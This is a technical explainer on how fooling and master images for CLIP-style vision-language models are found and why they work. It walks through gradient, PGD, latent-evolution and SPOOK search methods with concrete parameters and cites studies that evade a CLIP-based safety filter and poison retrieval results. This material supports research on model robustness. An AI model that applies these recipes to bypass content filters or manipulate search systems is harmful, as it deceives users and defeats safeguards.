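# Fooling images for CLIP-style vision-language models: how they are found and why they look as they do

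## How CLIP scores an image against a label, and what a fooling image is

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a neural network that takes an image and a text label, such as a class name, title or caption, and returns one score for how well they match. Many later models share this design. The score is a good guide to what the image shows for ordinary photographs, but not for images in general. A computer search can find images that look to a person like static, a few coloured dots or an abstract pattern, yet score higher for "a photo of a spaniel" than photographs of spaniels do. These are called fooling images, and they are possible because of how the model computes the score.

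### Two encoders and one score

CLIP consists of two networks that work separately until the last step. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns the label into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried several image encoders in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP. The most widely used are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches. Names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 give the size of the network (base or large) and the width of a patch in pixels. The base models produce 512 numbers per image, and the large one produces 768.

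The CLIP score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

s(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖f(c)‖)

Here g(x) is the embedding of image x, and f(c) is the embedding of label c. The dot means multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding the results, and the bars mean the length of each embedding as a vector. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the embeddings' directions. The score is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

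Both encoders learn from a matching exercise. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs, computes the cosine of every image with every text (over a billion combinations) and adjusts the encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the wrong combinations lower. For image number i the quantity to minimise is

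loss = −log [ exp(a · s(xᵢ, cᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(a · s(xᵢ, cⱼ)) ]

where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch and a is a scale factor that the model learns along with everything else. A mirror-image term asks which image belongs to a given text, and training averages the two. This is contrastive training: nobody tells the model what a picture contains, only which text came with it and which texts did not.

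The finished model has two main uses. In zero-shot classification, the user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", embeds the sentences and picks the one that scores highest for the image. "Zero-shot" means the model needs no labelled examples of those classes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet50, an established classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training examples, according to the page that accompanies the released code, OpenAI's *CLIP*.

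Image retrieval compares many images against one text, rather than many labels against one image. A search engine embeds its pictures in advance, embeds the query when it arrives and returns the nearest pictures. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) published 400 million image embeddings with indices for this kind of search. A fooling image that scores higher with its target label than with other labels may still score lower with that label than other images do.

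### Why a good match scores only about 0.3

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used a ViT-L/14 model to score ten famous paintings against ten captions giving title and artist. Even correct matches scored well below the maximum of 1. Every painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for its own title (the *Mona Lisa* scored 0.32) and between 0.03 and 0.20 for the titles of the others. An image of random noise scored 0.12 to 0.18 for the same titles, higher than many of the paintings scored for a wrong title.

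Photographs behave much the same. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenCLIP, a family of openly available CLIP-style models, and found an average score of 0.27 for ImageNet photographs against their class label and 0.34 for photographs against the averaged embedding of their captions. A blank white canvas averaged 0.18 on the class labels. People who build datasets use cut-offs in the same range when they filter out images whose captions do not fit, according to CLIP. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) lists a threshold of 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of its successor. A third dataset, DataComp, keeps the best-scoring 30% of its pool, which puts the threshold at 0.281 with a ViT-B/32 model and at 0.243 with a ViT-L/14. A raw score therefore means little unless it is compared with other scores from the same model.

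These values are low partly because the loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every cosine in a batch leaves it unchanged. The differences don't have to be large either. With a scale factor of 100, a true pair at 0.30 against 32,767 wrong texts at 0.10 already gets a probability above 99.99%, and raising the pair to 0.5 would barely reduce the loss. Real batches contain wrong texts that score closer to the true pair, but the loss still pushes the true pair's cosine only weakly towards 1.

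Image and text embeddings also occupy separate regions of the shared space, which is known as the modality gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) linked the gap to mismatched training pairs and to a low "temperature" (one divided by the scale factor). The role of temperature is disputed. In experiments reported in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024), raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 during training narrowed the gap. However, according to a theorem in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), temperature has at most an indirect influence. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) attributes the gap to the contrastive loss itself when the two encoders are independent.

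### How a small lead becomes near-certainty

Scores of 0.33 and 0.27 look like neighbours. In classification they are not, because the model does not report the cosines as they stand. It multiplies them by the scale factor and passes them through the softmax, the same function that appears inside the loss:

p(label k) = exp(a · sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a · sⱼ)

The scale factor for the released model is 100. Radford and colleagues capped it at that value during training, and OpenAI describes the model's output as cosine similarities "times 100". In OpenCLIP, the factor starts at about 14 and typically reaches about 100, according to its documentation, Mintlify's *zero shot classification*.

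Using rounded averages from OpenCLIP, suppose an image scores 0.33 for one label and 0.18 for each of 999 others. The lead of 0.15 becomes 15 after scaling, and exp(15) is about 3.27 million. Dividing by the 999 other labels gives odds of roughly 3,270 to 1, or a probability of 99.97%. A photograph that scores 0.27, with the other labels still at 0.18, has a lead of 9 after scaling. Since exp(9) is about 8,100, the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability is 89%. Without the scale factor, the image at 0.33 would get a probability of 0.12%, barely more than the 0.1% it would get if all the scores were equal.

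In this example, the label reaches half the probability at a score of about 0.25, and each further 0.01 multiplies its odds by 2.7. In OpenAI's sample output, the model gives a picture of a diagram 99.3% for "a diagram" and 0.4% for "a dog". Working back through the softmax, we find that the two cosines are only 0.055 apart.

The winning label has a larger lead in this example than in real scores. The 1,000 ImageNet classes include many dog breeds, and an image that scores 0.33 for one spaniel may well score high for another. If just one other label scores 0.32, the winning label's probability falls from 99.97% to 73%. The probability also depends on which labels the user supplies. The probabilities add up to 100% even if no label fits the image, so a label may get a probability near 100% merely because the others scored worse.

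### Fooling images, master images and adversarial examples

A fooling image scores high for a label although people see nothing of the label in it. The term goes back to work on ordinary image classifiers by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They called an image "unrecognisable" if a person who did not know the label in advance could not recognise it. This is sensible because someone who has just read the word "baseball" can find hints of a baseball in many images. Studies define a "high" score differently. In some, the image must score higher than real photographs of the label, while in others the label must score higher than all other labels for that image.

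A master image is a single fooling image that scores high for many labels at once. Freiberger and colleagues introduced the idea for CLIP-style models and called their images CLIPMasterPrints. Their best one scored 0.54 or 0.55 for each of the ten painting titles, while no painting scored above 0.33. Softmax probabilities can be misleading here, because a classifier choosing among those ten titles would split the probability between them, and the master image would look like an undecided case. In a search engine, the same image would rank first for all ten queries. Freiberger and colleagues therefore worry chiefly about retrieval, where someone could slip one such image into a database and push down the true results for many search terms, whether to censor a topic or to advertise a product.

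Fooling images are related to adversarial examples, which are better known. An adversarial example is a recognisable picture that has been changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the model's answer. Nguyen and colleagues cite a network that labels a photograph of a lion correctly, then labels it a library after such a change. The altered photograph still has a correct label, whereas none of the available labels is correct for a fooling image made of static.

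Fooling images are harder to distinguish from adversarial examples when the search starts from an existing picture. Freiberger and colleagues also tried this, letting each colour value, from 0 to 255, change by at most 15. The result still looks like the original picture, overlaid with faint unnatural patterns, so it is made much like an adversarial example. But the permitted change is larger than such attacks usually need, and the method gave poor results with a limit of 10 or less. The result is still a fooling image by the definition above, because a person sees only a picture unrelated to the targeted labels.

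An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and nearly all such lists look like static. Photographs, paintings and drawings occupy a thin region among them, which researchers call the manifold of natural images. An image far from this region is called off-manifold. The training loss compares only images in the training data, so it does not directly limit the scores of images unlike them. An image can look natural to a person without being close to the manifold as the model represents it. In the experiment above, the altered picture looks much like the original, but their embeddings had a cosine of only 0.29.

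A white-box search for fooling images uses the model's weights to compute gradients, which show how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each pixel would move the score. A black-box search uses only the scores. It submits an image, reads the score, changes the image and tries again. Gupta and colleagues searched this way, as did Freiberger and colleagues in one of their three methods. Both kinds of search need a score that rises as the image improves.

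### Two measures of success

ASR@k, where ASR stands for attack success rate, measures how a fooling image does in the contest between labels. Gupta and colleagues made one image for each of N target labels. For each image they ranked all the labels by score. The rank of the intended label is

rᵢ = 1 + the number of other labels that score higher for image i

and ASR@k is the share of the N images for which rᵢ is at most k. With 1,000 labels, an image that has nothing to do with its target would reach ASR@1 in 0.1% of cases and ASR@5 in 0.5%. Their OpenCLIP images for ImageNet labels reached 94.1% and 98.5%.

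POI, the percentage of outperformed images, is the share of real photographs that score lower for their own label than the fooling image does. Freiberger and colleagues computed it over all the photographs of the targeted classes in ImageNet's validation set, which came to 1,250 (25 classes with 50 photographs each). Their best white-box image had a POI of 99.92%, meaning it outperformed all but one of the photographs. Their black-box image had a POI of 97.92%, outperforming all but 26.

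An image can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Its label may rank first with a mediocre score because all the other labels score even lower, while most photographs of the thing score higher on that label. A master image for 25 labels may outscore nearly every photograph on all of them, but only one of those labels can rank first.

### Three connections with art

Art is involved in this subject in three largely unrelated ways. One is that the label may be the title of a painting. Freiberger and colleagues chose famous paintings because they were very probably in the model's training data and are hard to confuse, which gives clear scores for right and wrong titles. This choice does not make the resulting image artistic. Their strongest image for the ten titles looks close to pure static, and it scores 0.54 for both Picasso's *Guernica* and Klimt's *The Kiss*.

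The search can also start from any existing painting or photograph. The composition and brushwork in the result then come from the original picture, and the score comes from the faint pattern the search adds on top.

A fooling image can also look like abstract art, even when neither the label nor the starting point had any connection with it. Nguyen and colleagues obtained bold, regular designs for everyday ImageNet classes. Their image for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" is a grid of buttons. When they let the search set every pixel separately, it produced static instead.

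## Finding fooling images with gradients

Anyone who has a model's weights can find a fooling image using gradients, which are also used to train the model. Training uses them to adjust the weights so that matching image-text pairs score higher. A white-box search uses them to adjust the image instead, keeping the weights fixed, so that the image scores higher for a chosen label.

### Gradient ascent for one label

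The simplest version starts from an image of random pixel values. The image encoder turns this image into an embedding, and the score is the cosine between that embedding and the label's, which stays fixed throughout the search. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the score back to the image, to find how fast the score rises as each pixel value increases. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, and a single backward pass computes the derivatives for all of them, whereas nudging the values one at a time would take 338,688 extra runs of the encoder.

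Every value then moves a little in the direction that raises the score:

x ← x + η ∇s(x, c)

Here ∇s(x, c) is the list of derivatives, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The search repeats this step a fixed number of times or until the score stops rising. A step that is too large can lower the score, so it makes sense to keep the highest-scoring image rather than the last one, as Freiberger and colleagues did in runs with up to 1,000 labels.

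The score of a good photograph is not a natural stopping point. Write ĝ and f̂ for the image and label embeddings, each scaled to length 1. The score rises fastest when the image embedding moves in the direction

f̂ − s ĝ

which is the label's direction minus the part that the image embedding already shares with it. The length of this vector is √(1 − s²). It is 1 at a score of 0, 0.95 at a score of 0.30 and still 0.84 at 0.55, so the pull towards the label is almost as strong at the level of a matching photograph as it was at the start. Whether the image can follow depends on the encoder, and in practice it can follow a long way.

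Freiberger and colleagues used a ViT-L/14 model, one random starting image, 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.1. Their runs aimed at several labels at once, but each step followed the gradient for only the label with the lowest score at that moment. They replaced the plain update with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps a running average of each pixel value's derivative and divides it by a running estimate of the derivative's typical size. A pixel value whose derivative keeps the same sign therefore moves by about the learning rate at every step, whether the derivative is large or tiny. This spreads the change over the whole image.

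### Why static can raise the score

A single pixel value has almost no influence on the score, but there are hundreds of thousands of them. For small changes, the new score is roughly the old one plus the sum of each change times its derivative:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ dᵢ

where δᵢ is the change in value number i and dᵢ is its derivative. If no value may change by more than ε, the best choice is to raise every value with a positive derivative by ε and lower every value with a negative one by ε. All the terms in the sum are then positive, and the score rises by

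ε × (number of values) × (mean size of the derivatives)

Suppose the colours run from 0 to 1, the mean size of the derivatives is 0.00001 (an assumed figure), and each of the 338,688 values may change by 15/255, or about 0.0588. The score can then rise by 0.0588 × 338,688 × 0.00001, or about 0.20. That is enough to take an unrelated image from 0.13 to 0.33, the score of the best-matching painting in the earlier example. Changing a single value would raise the score by about 0.0000006 on average.

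The effect on the score depends on the direction of each change. If every value changed by the same 15 levels but up or down at random, the terms would mostly cancel. With derivatives of equal size, the typical change in the score would shrink by a factor of √338,688, or 582, to about 0.0003. Random static and optimised static can therefore look equally meaningless to a person but get very different scores from the encoder.

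Measurements suggest that the assumed derivative is too low, at least for some models. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) altered ImageNet photographs to match unrelated labels according to ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and sound in one space and whose image encoder comes from CLIP. When each value could change by only one grey level, the average cosine with the target label rose from 0.09 to 0.57. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the formula gives this rise only if the mean derivative is about 0.0008, about 80 times the assumed figure. With the same derivative, the formula gives a cosine of about 2 at four grey levels, but a cosine cannot exceed 1, and the measured value was 0.87. The derivatives change as the image changes, so a real search has to recompute them at every step.

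None of this explains why the changes should look like static rather than, say, smooth shading. The score contains no term that ties a pixel's change to that of its neighbour, so one may go up and the next down if that is how their derivatives fall. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) ran gradient searches from a noisy grey image on OpenCLIP models. With an ordinary encoder and a text as the target, they got mainly noise. (The same search on a robust encoder gave recognisable features of the label.)

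The noise in these images comes at least partly from the path that the gradients take through pixel space, though it may also matter that no natural image lies close to a text embedding. Croce and colleagues tested this by using the embedding of a photograph as the target. The photograph itself would score a perfect 1, but the search on an ordinary encoder still produced noise. Starting from a noisy image also contributes, since nothing in the search removes noise that does not lower the score.

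Gradient ascent works from a noisy start because each step adjusts all the values at once. Noise seriously hinders searches that change one value at a time. Gupta and colleagues, for example, found that their black-box method nearly always failed when it started from dense random noise.

### Starting from an existing picture

The search can also begin with a photograph or painting and keep the result close to it. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its name comes from minimising a loss, here the negative of the score, so in terms of the score it is still an ascent:

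x ← Π [ x + α · sign(∇s(x, c)) ]

The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every value with a non-zero derivative moves by the same amount α. Each step is a small version of the best change calculated above. The projection Π is clipping in this case. If a value has moved more than ε from its original value, Π sets it to the nearest permitted value.

Freiberger and colleagues worked in whole grey levels, with α = 1, ε = 15 and 1,000 steps. A value that starts at 120 can then range from 105 to 135. If its derivative stays positive, it reaches 135 after 15 steps, and clipping holds it there until the sign changes. The remaining steps are still useful because the derivatives change as other pixels change, and many values must reverse direction.

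The limit makes the fooling image only slightly less effective. For 25 ImageNet labels, the altered picture had a POI of 99.76%, meaning it outscored all but three of the 1,250 photographs. The image found by searching from random static, with no such limit, outscored all but one.

### How small the change can be

Freiberger and colleagues got poor results with limits of 10 or less, which they took as a sign that a master image cannot stay close to a natural picture. The first-order estimate is consistent with at least the direction of their results, since under the same assumptions a limit of 10 allows a rise of 0.13 instead of 0.20.

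Other searches have succeeded with much smaller pixel changes. Zhang, Jha and colleagues targeted one label at a time, ran 7,500 steps and tried several limits on how much each pixel could change. With a limit of one grey level, ImageBind assigned the target label to 93% of the altered photographs, and with four or more levels it did so for all of them. The average cosine similarity between photographs and their correct labels was only 0.29.

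Reaching one label is easier than reaching many, so this alone does not contradict the finding about master images. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) offers a closer comparison. It uses 1,000 steps of PGD to move a picture towards the average embedding of 100 captions, then ranks the altered picture against 5,000 photographs for each of 25,000 captions. A limit of eight levels was enough for the altered picture to rank first for most of these captions.

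| Limit in grey levels (ImageBind) | Average cosine when aimed at one label | Captions for which the picture ranks first when aimed at the average of 100 captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.87 | not tested |
| 8 | 0.92 | 62.8% |
| 16 | 0.96 | 85.1% |
| 32 | 0.97 | 90.5% |
| 64 | not tested | 91.5% |

In both columns, the score gains shrink quickly as the limit rises. Doubling the limit from 16 to 32 levels adds little to the score but makes the pattern much easier to see.

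The threshold between 10 and 15 levels therefore applies to one set-up, and CLIP-style models can be fooled at lower limits. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, though it isn't known which matters most. Freiberger and colleagues used a different model and tried to raise the lowest score among their labels, which is harder than raising an average. They also moved each value by a whole grey level at every step. With a limit of 10, each value then has only 21 possible settings, so the search can't make fine adjustments.

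Croce and colleagues used a limit of eight levels in an attack on a filter that classifies a picture as safe or unsafe according to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space of an OpenCLIP model. The attack altered unsafe pictures so that their embeddings moved towards those of 16 safe ones. The filter recognised 91.6% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 4.2% after it.

### Looking natural and being off-manifold

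Freiberger and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.29 between the embeddings of their altered picture and its original. That is low for two images, though it would be a good score between a photograph and its caption. Zhang, Suya and colleagues report that in ImageBind, a random image has an average cosine of 0.292 with other images. Averages differ between models, so the comparison with ViT-L/14 is only rough, but it suggests that the altered picture is about as far from its original as an unrelated picture would be.

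I think Freiberger and colleagues are right to conclude that the altered picture is off-manifold for the model, but the cosine of 0.29 doesn't establish it.

An embedding can move far from its original position and still end up among those of other natural pictures, as happened in the attack on the safety filter. The scores are better evidence than distance that the altered picture's embedding is unlike those of natural pictures. The altered picture scored at least 0.45 for each of ten painting titles, and none of the real paintings came close to that.

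For single labels, with a limit of 16 levels, Zhang, Jha and colleagues reached an average cosine of 0.96 with the target text, an angle of about 16 degrees. A photograph that scores 0.35 for the same text is about 70 degrees from it. The altered picture and that photograph must therefore be at least 53 degrees apart, so their cosine is at most 0.60. No photograph with an ordinary score can be a close neighbour of the altered picture, even though the altered picture differs from a real photograph by no more than 16 levels anywhere.

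Some defences try to move such pictures back towards the manifold of natural images. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) does this by redrawing altered pictures with generative models before ImageBind embeds them.

### FoCLIP: restrictions inside the objective

PGD enforces its limit by clipping. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, put their restrictions into the quantity that the search minimises:

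L = L_align + α · L_var + β · L_pixel

The alignment term is the negative of the average CLIP score over the target labels, so lowering it raises that average. The second term is the variance of those scores, which penalises an image that scores very well on some labels and badly on others. The third penalises pixel values outside a chosen range, in proportion to their distance from it. The weights α and β balance the terms. With a single label, the variance is zero and the method reduces to gradient ascent with a penalty on out-of-range pixel values.

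That penalty is much looser than the limit in PGD. With a range from 0 to 1, a pixel can go from black to white without being penalized. The starting picture (sunflowers, in the main experiment) probably survives because the steps are small. Chen and colleagues used plain gradient descent for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 7 and a momentum of 0.5, so each update includes half of the previous one. The steps are small even though 7 is far larger than Adam's 0.1, because here the learning rate multiplies the raw derivative. With the assumed derivative of 0.00001, a value that moved in the same direction at every step would change by about 36 grey levels over the whole run.

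Chen and colleagues report an average rise in CLIP score of 27.3% on ImageNet labels and 42.7% on painting titles, but the baseline is unclear. Their images averaged about 0.66 on the painting titles, while a 42.7% rise from a correct painting's score of 0.32 would give only 0.46. The figures may be percentage points, or they may be measured from some other starting score. Either way, their images scored higher than the CLIPMasterPrints they reproduced for comparison.

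The cause of the rise is harder to identify. The two methods differ in their starting image, optimiser, learning rate and objective, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the new terms. To examine those terms, Chen and colleagues ran an ablation in which they removed the pixel penalty, then the variance term, then both. They kept the alignment term throughout, since without it nothing in the objective would push the image to match the labels. They conclude that each term has its own function and that the full objective combines a relatively high score with good visual quality. This conclusion is qualitative and does not establish how much of the rise each term accounts for.

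Their experiments with the permitted colour range give a further reason for caution. A range from −0.15 to 0.8 led to an unclear image with a score of about 0.2, while the slightly wider range from −0.17 to 0.90 led to a very clear one with a score of about 0.64. The range from 0 to 1 gave nearly 0.66. Such a jump between similar settings looks more like an unstable search than a steady effect of the penalty. Chen and colleagues suggest that values outside the normal range may upset the gradients, but they present this as speculation. (The paper also proposes a way to detect such images by converting them to greyscale.)

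### Using another model's gradients

All these searches need the weights of some model, though not necessarily those of the model under attack. Zhang, Jha and colleagues computed gradients on one encoder and tested the altered pictures on others, with a limit of 16 levels. Pictures made with an OpenCLIP vision transformer always fooled ImageBind, which builds on a closely related vision transformer from the CLIP family, but never fooled an OpenCLIP model with a ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder. Pictures made with both OpenCLIP models together fooled ImageBind in 100% of cases and AudioCLIP, which is related to the ResNet model, in 90%.

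Pictures aimed at many captions transfer less reliably to other models. Zhang, Suya and colleagues used three models to make each picture and a fourth to test it. On the OpenCLIP vision transformer, the pictures ranked first for about 76% of captions, and the three models used to make them included the related model ImageBind. On the ResNet-50 model, they ranked first for only 0.1%. The three models in that test included AudioCLIP, and single-label pictures made with AudioCLIP had fooled the ResNet-50 model in 92% of cases. An attacker who can't find a similar enough public model has to work from the scores that the target returns.

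## Finding fooling images from scores alone

Someone without the model's weights can't compute gradients, and estimating them by changing each colour value slightly in turn would take far too many queries. Two black-box searches for CLIP-style models avoid this problem. Latent variable evolution searches over a much shorter list of numbers, which a decoder turns into an image. SPOOK changes pixels directly, but only a few hundred of their colour values.

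### Why CMA-ES can't search the pixels directly

An evolution strategy scores a batch of random candidates, then draws the next batch closer to the best of them. Latent variable evolution uses a version called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws candidates from a multivariate normal distribution, so they form a cloud around a centre, and a covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape. If the search covers n numbers, the matrix is n by n, and each entry off the diagonal shows how much two of the numbers tend to rise and fall together.

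An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the matrix would have 22.7 billion entries and take up 181 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. At 336 by 336 pixels, it would take up 918 gigabytes. The computing time per candidate also grows with n². Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives a formula for this time on a Pentium 4. By this formula, CMA-ES spends about 0.3 seconds on a candidate with 3,136 numbers and about 11 minutes on one with 150,528, not counting scoring. Modern hardware is far faster, but the second time would still be about 2,300 times the first.

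Learning useful values for the matrix takes even longer. By Hansen's rule of thumb, CMA-ES needs about n²/μ iterations to replace most of the matrix's initial content, where μ is the effective number of candidates behind each update, typically a quarter of the batch. For n = 150,528 and the standard batch of 39, that is about 2.3 billion iterations.

A strategy that kept its cloud round and ignored the matrix would still be slow. The simplest test problem for these methods is to minimise the squared distance to a fixed point. A well-tuned evolution strategy shortens that distance by only about a fifth for every n candidates it scores. The CLIP score is a harder function than this, so n matters even when nothing has to learn a covariance. (Simpler evolutionary algorithms can run on raw pixels, as Nguyen and colleagues showed for classifiers with one called MAP-Elites.)

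### From fingerprints to CLIP scores

Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) introduced latent variable evolution in *DeepMasterPrints* to attack fingerprint readers. A phone's sensor is small and captures only part of a finger, so the phone stores several partial prints and unlocks if a new one matches any of them. Bontrager and colleagues looked for a synthetic partial print that would match as many people as possible.

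A generator trained on real fingerprints turned a list of 100 numbers, called latent variables, into a picture of a print. CMA-ES searched for the best 100 numbers, scoring each list by how many people its print matched. Gradients were not available because the score was a count and the inner workings of the commercial matching software were hidden. Each search ran for three days.

The best synthetic print matched 22.5% of the people in the test set when the software was set to wrongly accept 0.1% of pairs of prints from different people. Each person had 12 partial prints on file, so an average print would match about 1.2% of people if the 12 comparisons were independent. At a stricter setting of 0.01%, the success rate fell to 1.1%. The prints sometimes worked on other software too. At the 0.1% setting, one that the search evolved with a different generator matched 23% of people on an older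 matcher and 0.8% on a newer one.

The generator was supposed to keep the search among realistic fingerprints, but it only partly did so. In some cases, the average latent variable ended up more than three standard deviations outside the range used in training, and the prints were visibly distorted. The matching software still found about 20 minutiae (the ridge endings and forks that identify a fingerprint) in each.

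Freiberger and colleagues applied the method to CLIP, using a generator that restricts the image far less. In Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, a diffusion network produces a compact latent version of a picture and a decoder expands it into pixels. Freiberger and colleagues used only the decoder. Without the diffusion network, nothing steers the latent numbers towards those of a realistic picture, and the resulting images are grainy, high-contrast patterns. This suited them because they suspected that a master image had to be off-manifold.

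The decoder enlarges its input eightfold in each direction, and the input has four numbers per position. A 336 × 336 pixel image therefore comes from 42 × 42 × 4 = 7,056 latent numbers, and a 224 × 224 pixel image from 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136. Each image has 48 times as many colour values as latent numbers, so the covariance matrix is 2,304 times smaller than it would be for colour values. It takes up about 400 megabytes for the larger image and 79 for the smaller.

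### One iteration of CMA-ES

Each iteration begins by drawing a batch of latent vectors around the current mean m:

zₖ = m + σ yₖ

Here yₖ is a random vector with covariance matrix C, and σ is the step size. Freiberger and colleagues began with a random mean and a step size of 1. The standard batch size is 4 + 3 ln n, which they rounded to 31 for 7,056 dimensions and 28 for 3,136. The batch grows very slowly with n. An earlier version of their work used 512 by 512 pixel images with 16,384 latent numbers, which required only 33 candidates per batch.

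The decoder turns each latent vector into an image, and the CLIP-style model scores that image against every target label. The image's overall score is the lowest of these, as in the gradient searches for master images. An image that scores 0.35 on nine labels and 0.15 on the tenth therefore ranks below one that scores 0.20 on all ten.

CMA-ES then ranks the candidates and moves the mean to a weighted average of the better half:

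m ← Σᵢ wᵢ z₍ᵢ₎

where z₍ᵢ₎ is the candidate in place i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the best candidates. The matrix changes in a similar way:

C ← (1 − c) C + c Σᵢ wᵢ y₍ᵢ₎ y₍ᵢ₎ᵀ

The last factor is a matrix that contains the product of every pair of entries in y₍ᵢ₎. If the successful candidates tend to have two latent numbers that are both high or both low, the entry for that pair grows, and later candidates are more likely to repeat the combination. The constant c is the learning rate. (The full method adds a term for the path of the mean over many iterations and gives negative weights to the worst candidates.)

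The step size σ depends on the path of the mean. It grows when successive moves of the mean point in similar directions, because fewer, longer steps would cover the same distance, and shrinks when the moves cancel each other out.

Only the ranking of the candidates affects these updates. If a service multiplies every cosine by 100, the search proceeds exactly as before.

### What latent variable evolution achieved

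For the ten painting titles, Freiberger and colleagues ran 18,000 iterations with 31 candidates each, so the model scored 558,000 images. For 25 ImageNet labels, they ran 50,000 iterations with 28 candidates each, or 1.4 million images. Their gradient search from random static took 1,000 steps for each task.

The evolved image still scored lower than the one found by gradient search. It reached a little over 0.33 on the painting titles, just enough to beat every painting on its own title, while the gradient search reached 0.54. On the ImageNet labels, it scored about 0.30, and its POI was two percentage points below that of the gradient search. Freiberger and colleagues suggest that it scored lower because the search had no gradients and because the decoder limits the image. Their comparison changes both at once, so it doesn't show which matters more.

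The covariance matrix probably contributed less than the method's name suggests. By Hansen's rule of thumb, replacing most of its initial content would take about 1.4 million iterations with 3,136 dimensions and 6.4 million with 7,056. If Freiberger and colleagues kept the standard learning rate, their runs covered less than 4% and 0.3% of that, respectively. CMA-ES can pick up a single dominant direction much sooner, in a number of evaluations proportional to the number of dimensions, so the matrix may have captured a few useful combinations, but it can't have captured most of them.

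The smaller space helps even without a well-trained matrix. The 558,000 images are 79 times the number of latent dimensions but only 1.6 times the number of colour values. On the simple test problem described above, a search with the first ratio nearly reaches the target, while a search with the second cuts the distance by about a third. Each latent number also changes a whole patch of pixels together, so a single random step alters the image far more coherently than independent changes to its pixels would.

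### SPOOK: one colour value at a time

Gupta and colleagues designed SPOOK without a decoder, batch or covariance matrix. It adapts a method for fooling image classifiers from Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*. The search starts from a blank white image of 224 by 224 pixels and repeats the following steps 50,000 times:

1. Pick at random one colour value (the red, green or blue of one pixel) that the search has not yet changed.
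2. Replace it with a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Score the new image against the target. If the score has risen, keep the change permanently. Otherwise, undo it.

This is the simplest form of hill climbing. The score can never fall, and each colour value changes at most once, though a value whose change failed can be picked again. The 50,000 random picks cover only about 28% of the 150,528 values.

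On a white canvas, every colour value starts at its maximum, so an edit can only lower it. Lowering a pixel's blue value makes the pixel yellowish, lowering green makes it pinkish, and lowering red makes it bluish green. The result looks like a blank page with a few hundred tiny coloured dots.

Gupta and colleagues tried this on three kinds of target, with 1,000 targets of each kind. For the first two, they used an OpenCLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The first kind was the ImageNet labels, written as "a photo of a ...". The second came from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five captions each, and each target was the average embedding of one photograph's captions.

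The third set used DINOv3, an image encoder trained on images without captions. It has no text encoder, so a label can't serve as the target. Instead, the target for each ImageNet class was the average of the DINOv3 embeddings of 50 photographs from that class, which Gupta and colleagues call a prototype. The score is the cosine between the embedding of the dotted image and the prototype.

### How often the dots find their target

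The table gives averages over all targets and five runs with different random choices.

| | OpenCLIP, ImageNet labels | OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | DINOv3, ImageNet prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the blank canvas | 0.176 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
| Score of real photographs | 0.267 | 0.340 | 0.580 |
| Score of SPOOK images | 0.331 | 0.351 | 0.537 |
| Colour values changed | 0.29% | 0.28% | 0.61% |
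| Intended target ranked first (ASR@1) | 94.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Intended target among the top five (ASR@5) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 94.9% |

For ImageNet labels, the search changed about 437 of the 150,528 colour values. These changes raised the average score well above that of real photographs and put the intended label first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. The gap was much smaller for Flickr30k captions, partly because an average of five detailed captions matches its photograph better than a bare class name matches a photograph of that class.

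On DINOv3, SPOOK images had a lower mean score than photographs but a higher median score (0.637 against 0.610). The mean was lower because a minority of searches went badly. The intended class had a median rank of 1 but a mean rank of 8.5. The photographs may also have had a small advantage, since the prototypes were averages of photographs from the same classes.

The DINOv3 result rules out one explanation of why such images exist. Whatever role text embeddings play in CLIP-style models, they can't be necessary for a nearly blank image to pass as a spaniel, because DINOv3 has none. (Within OpenCLIP, text targets were in fact easier to reach than image targets.)

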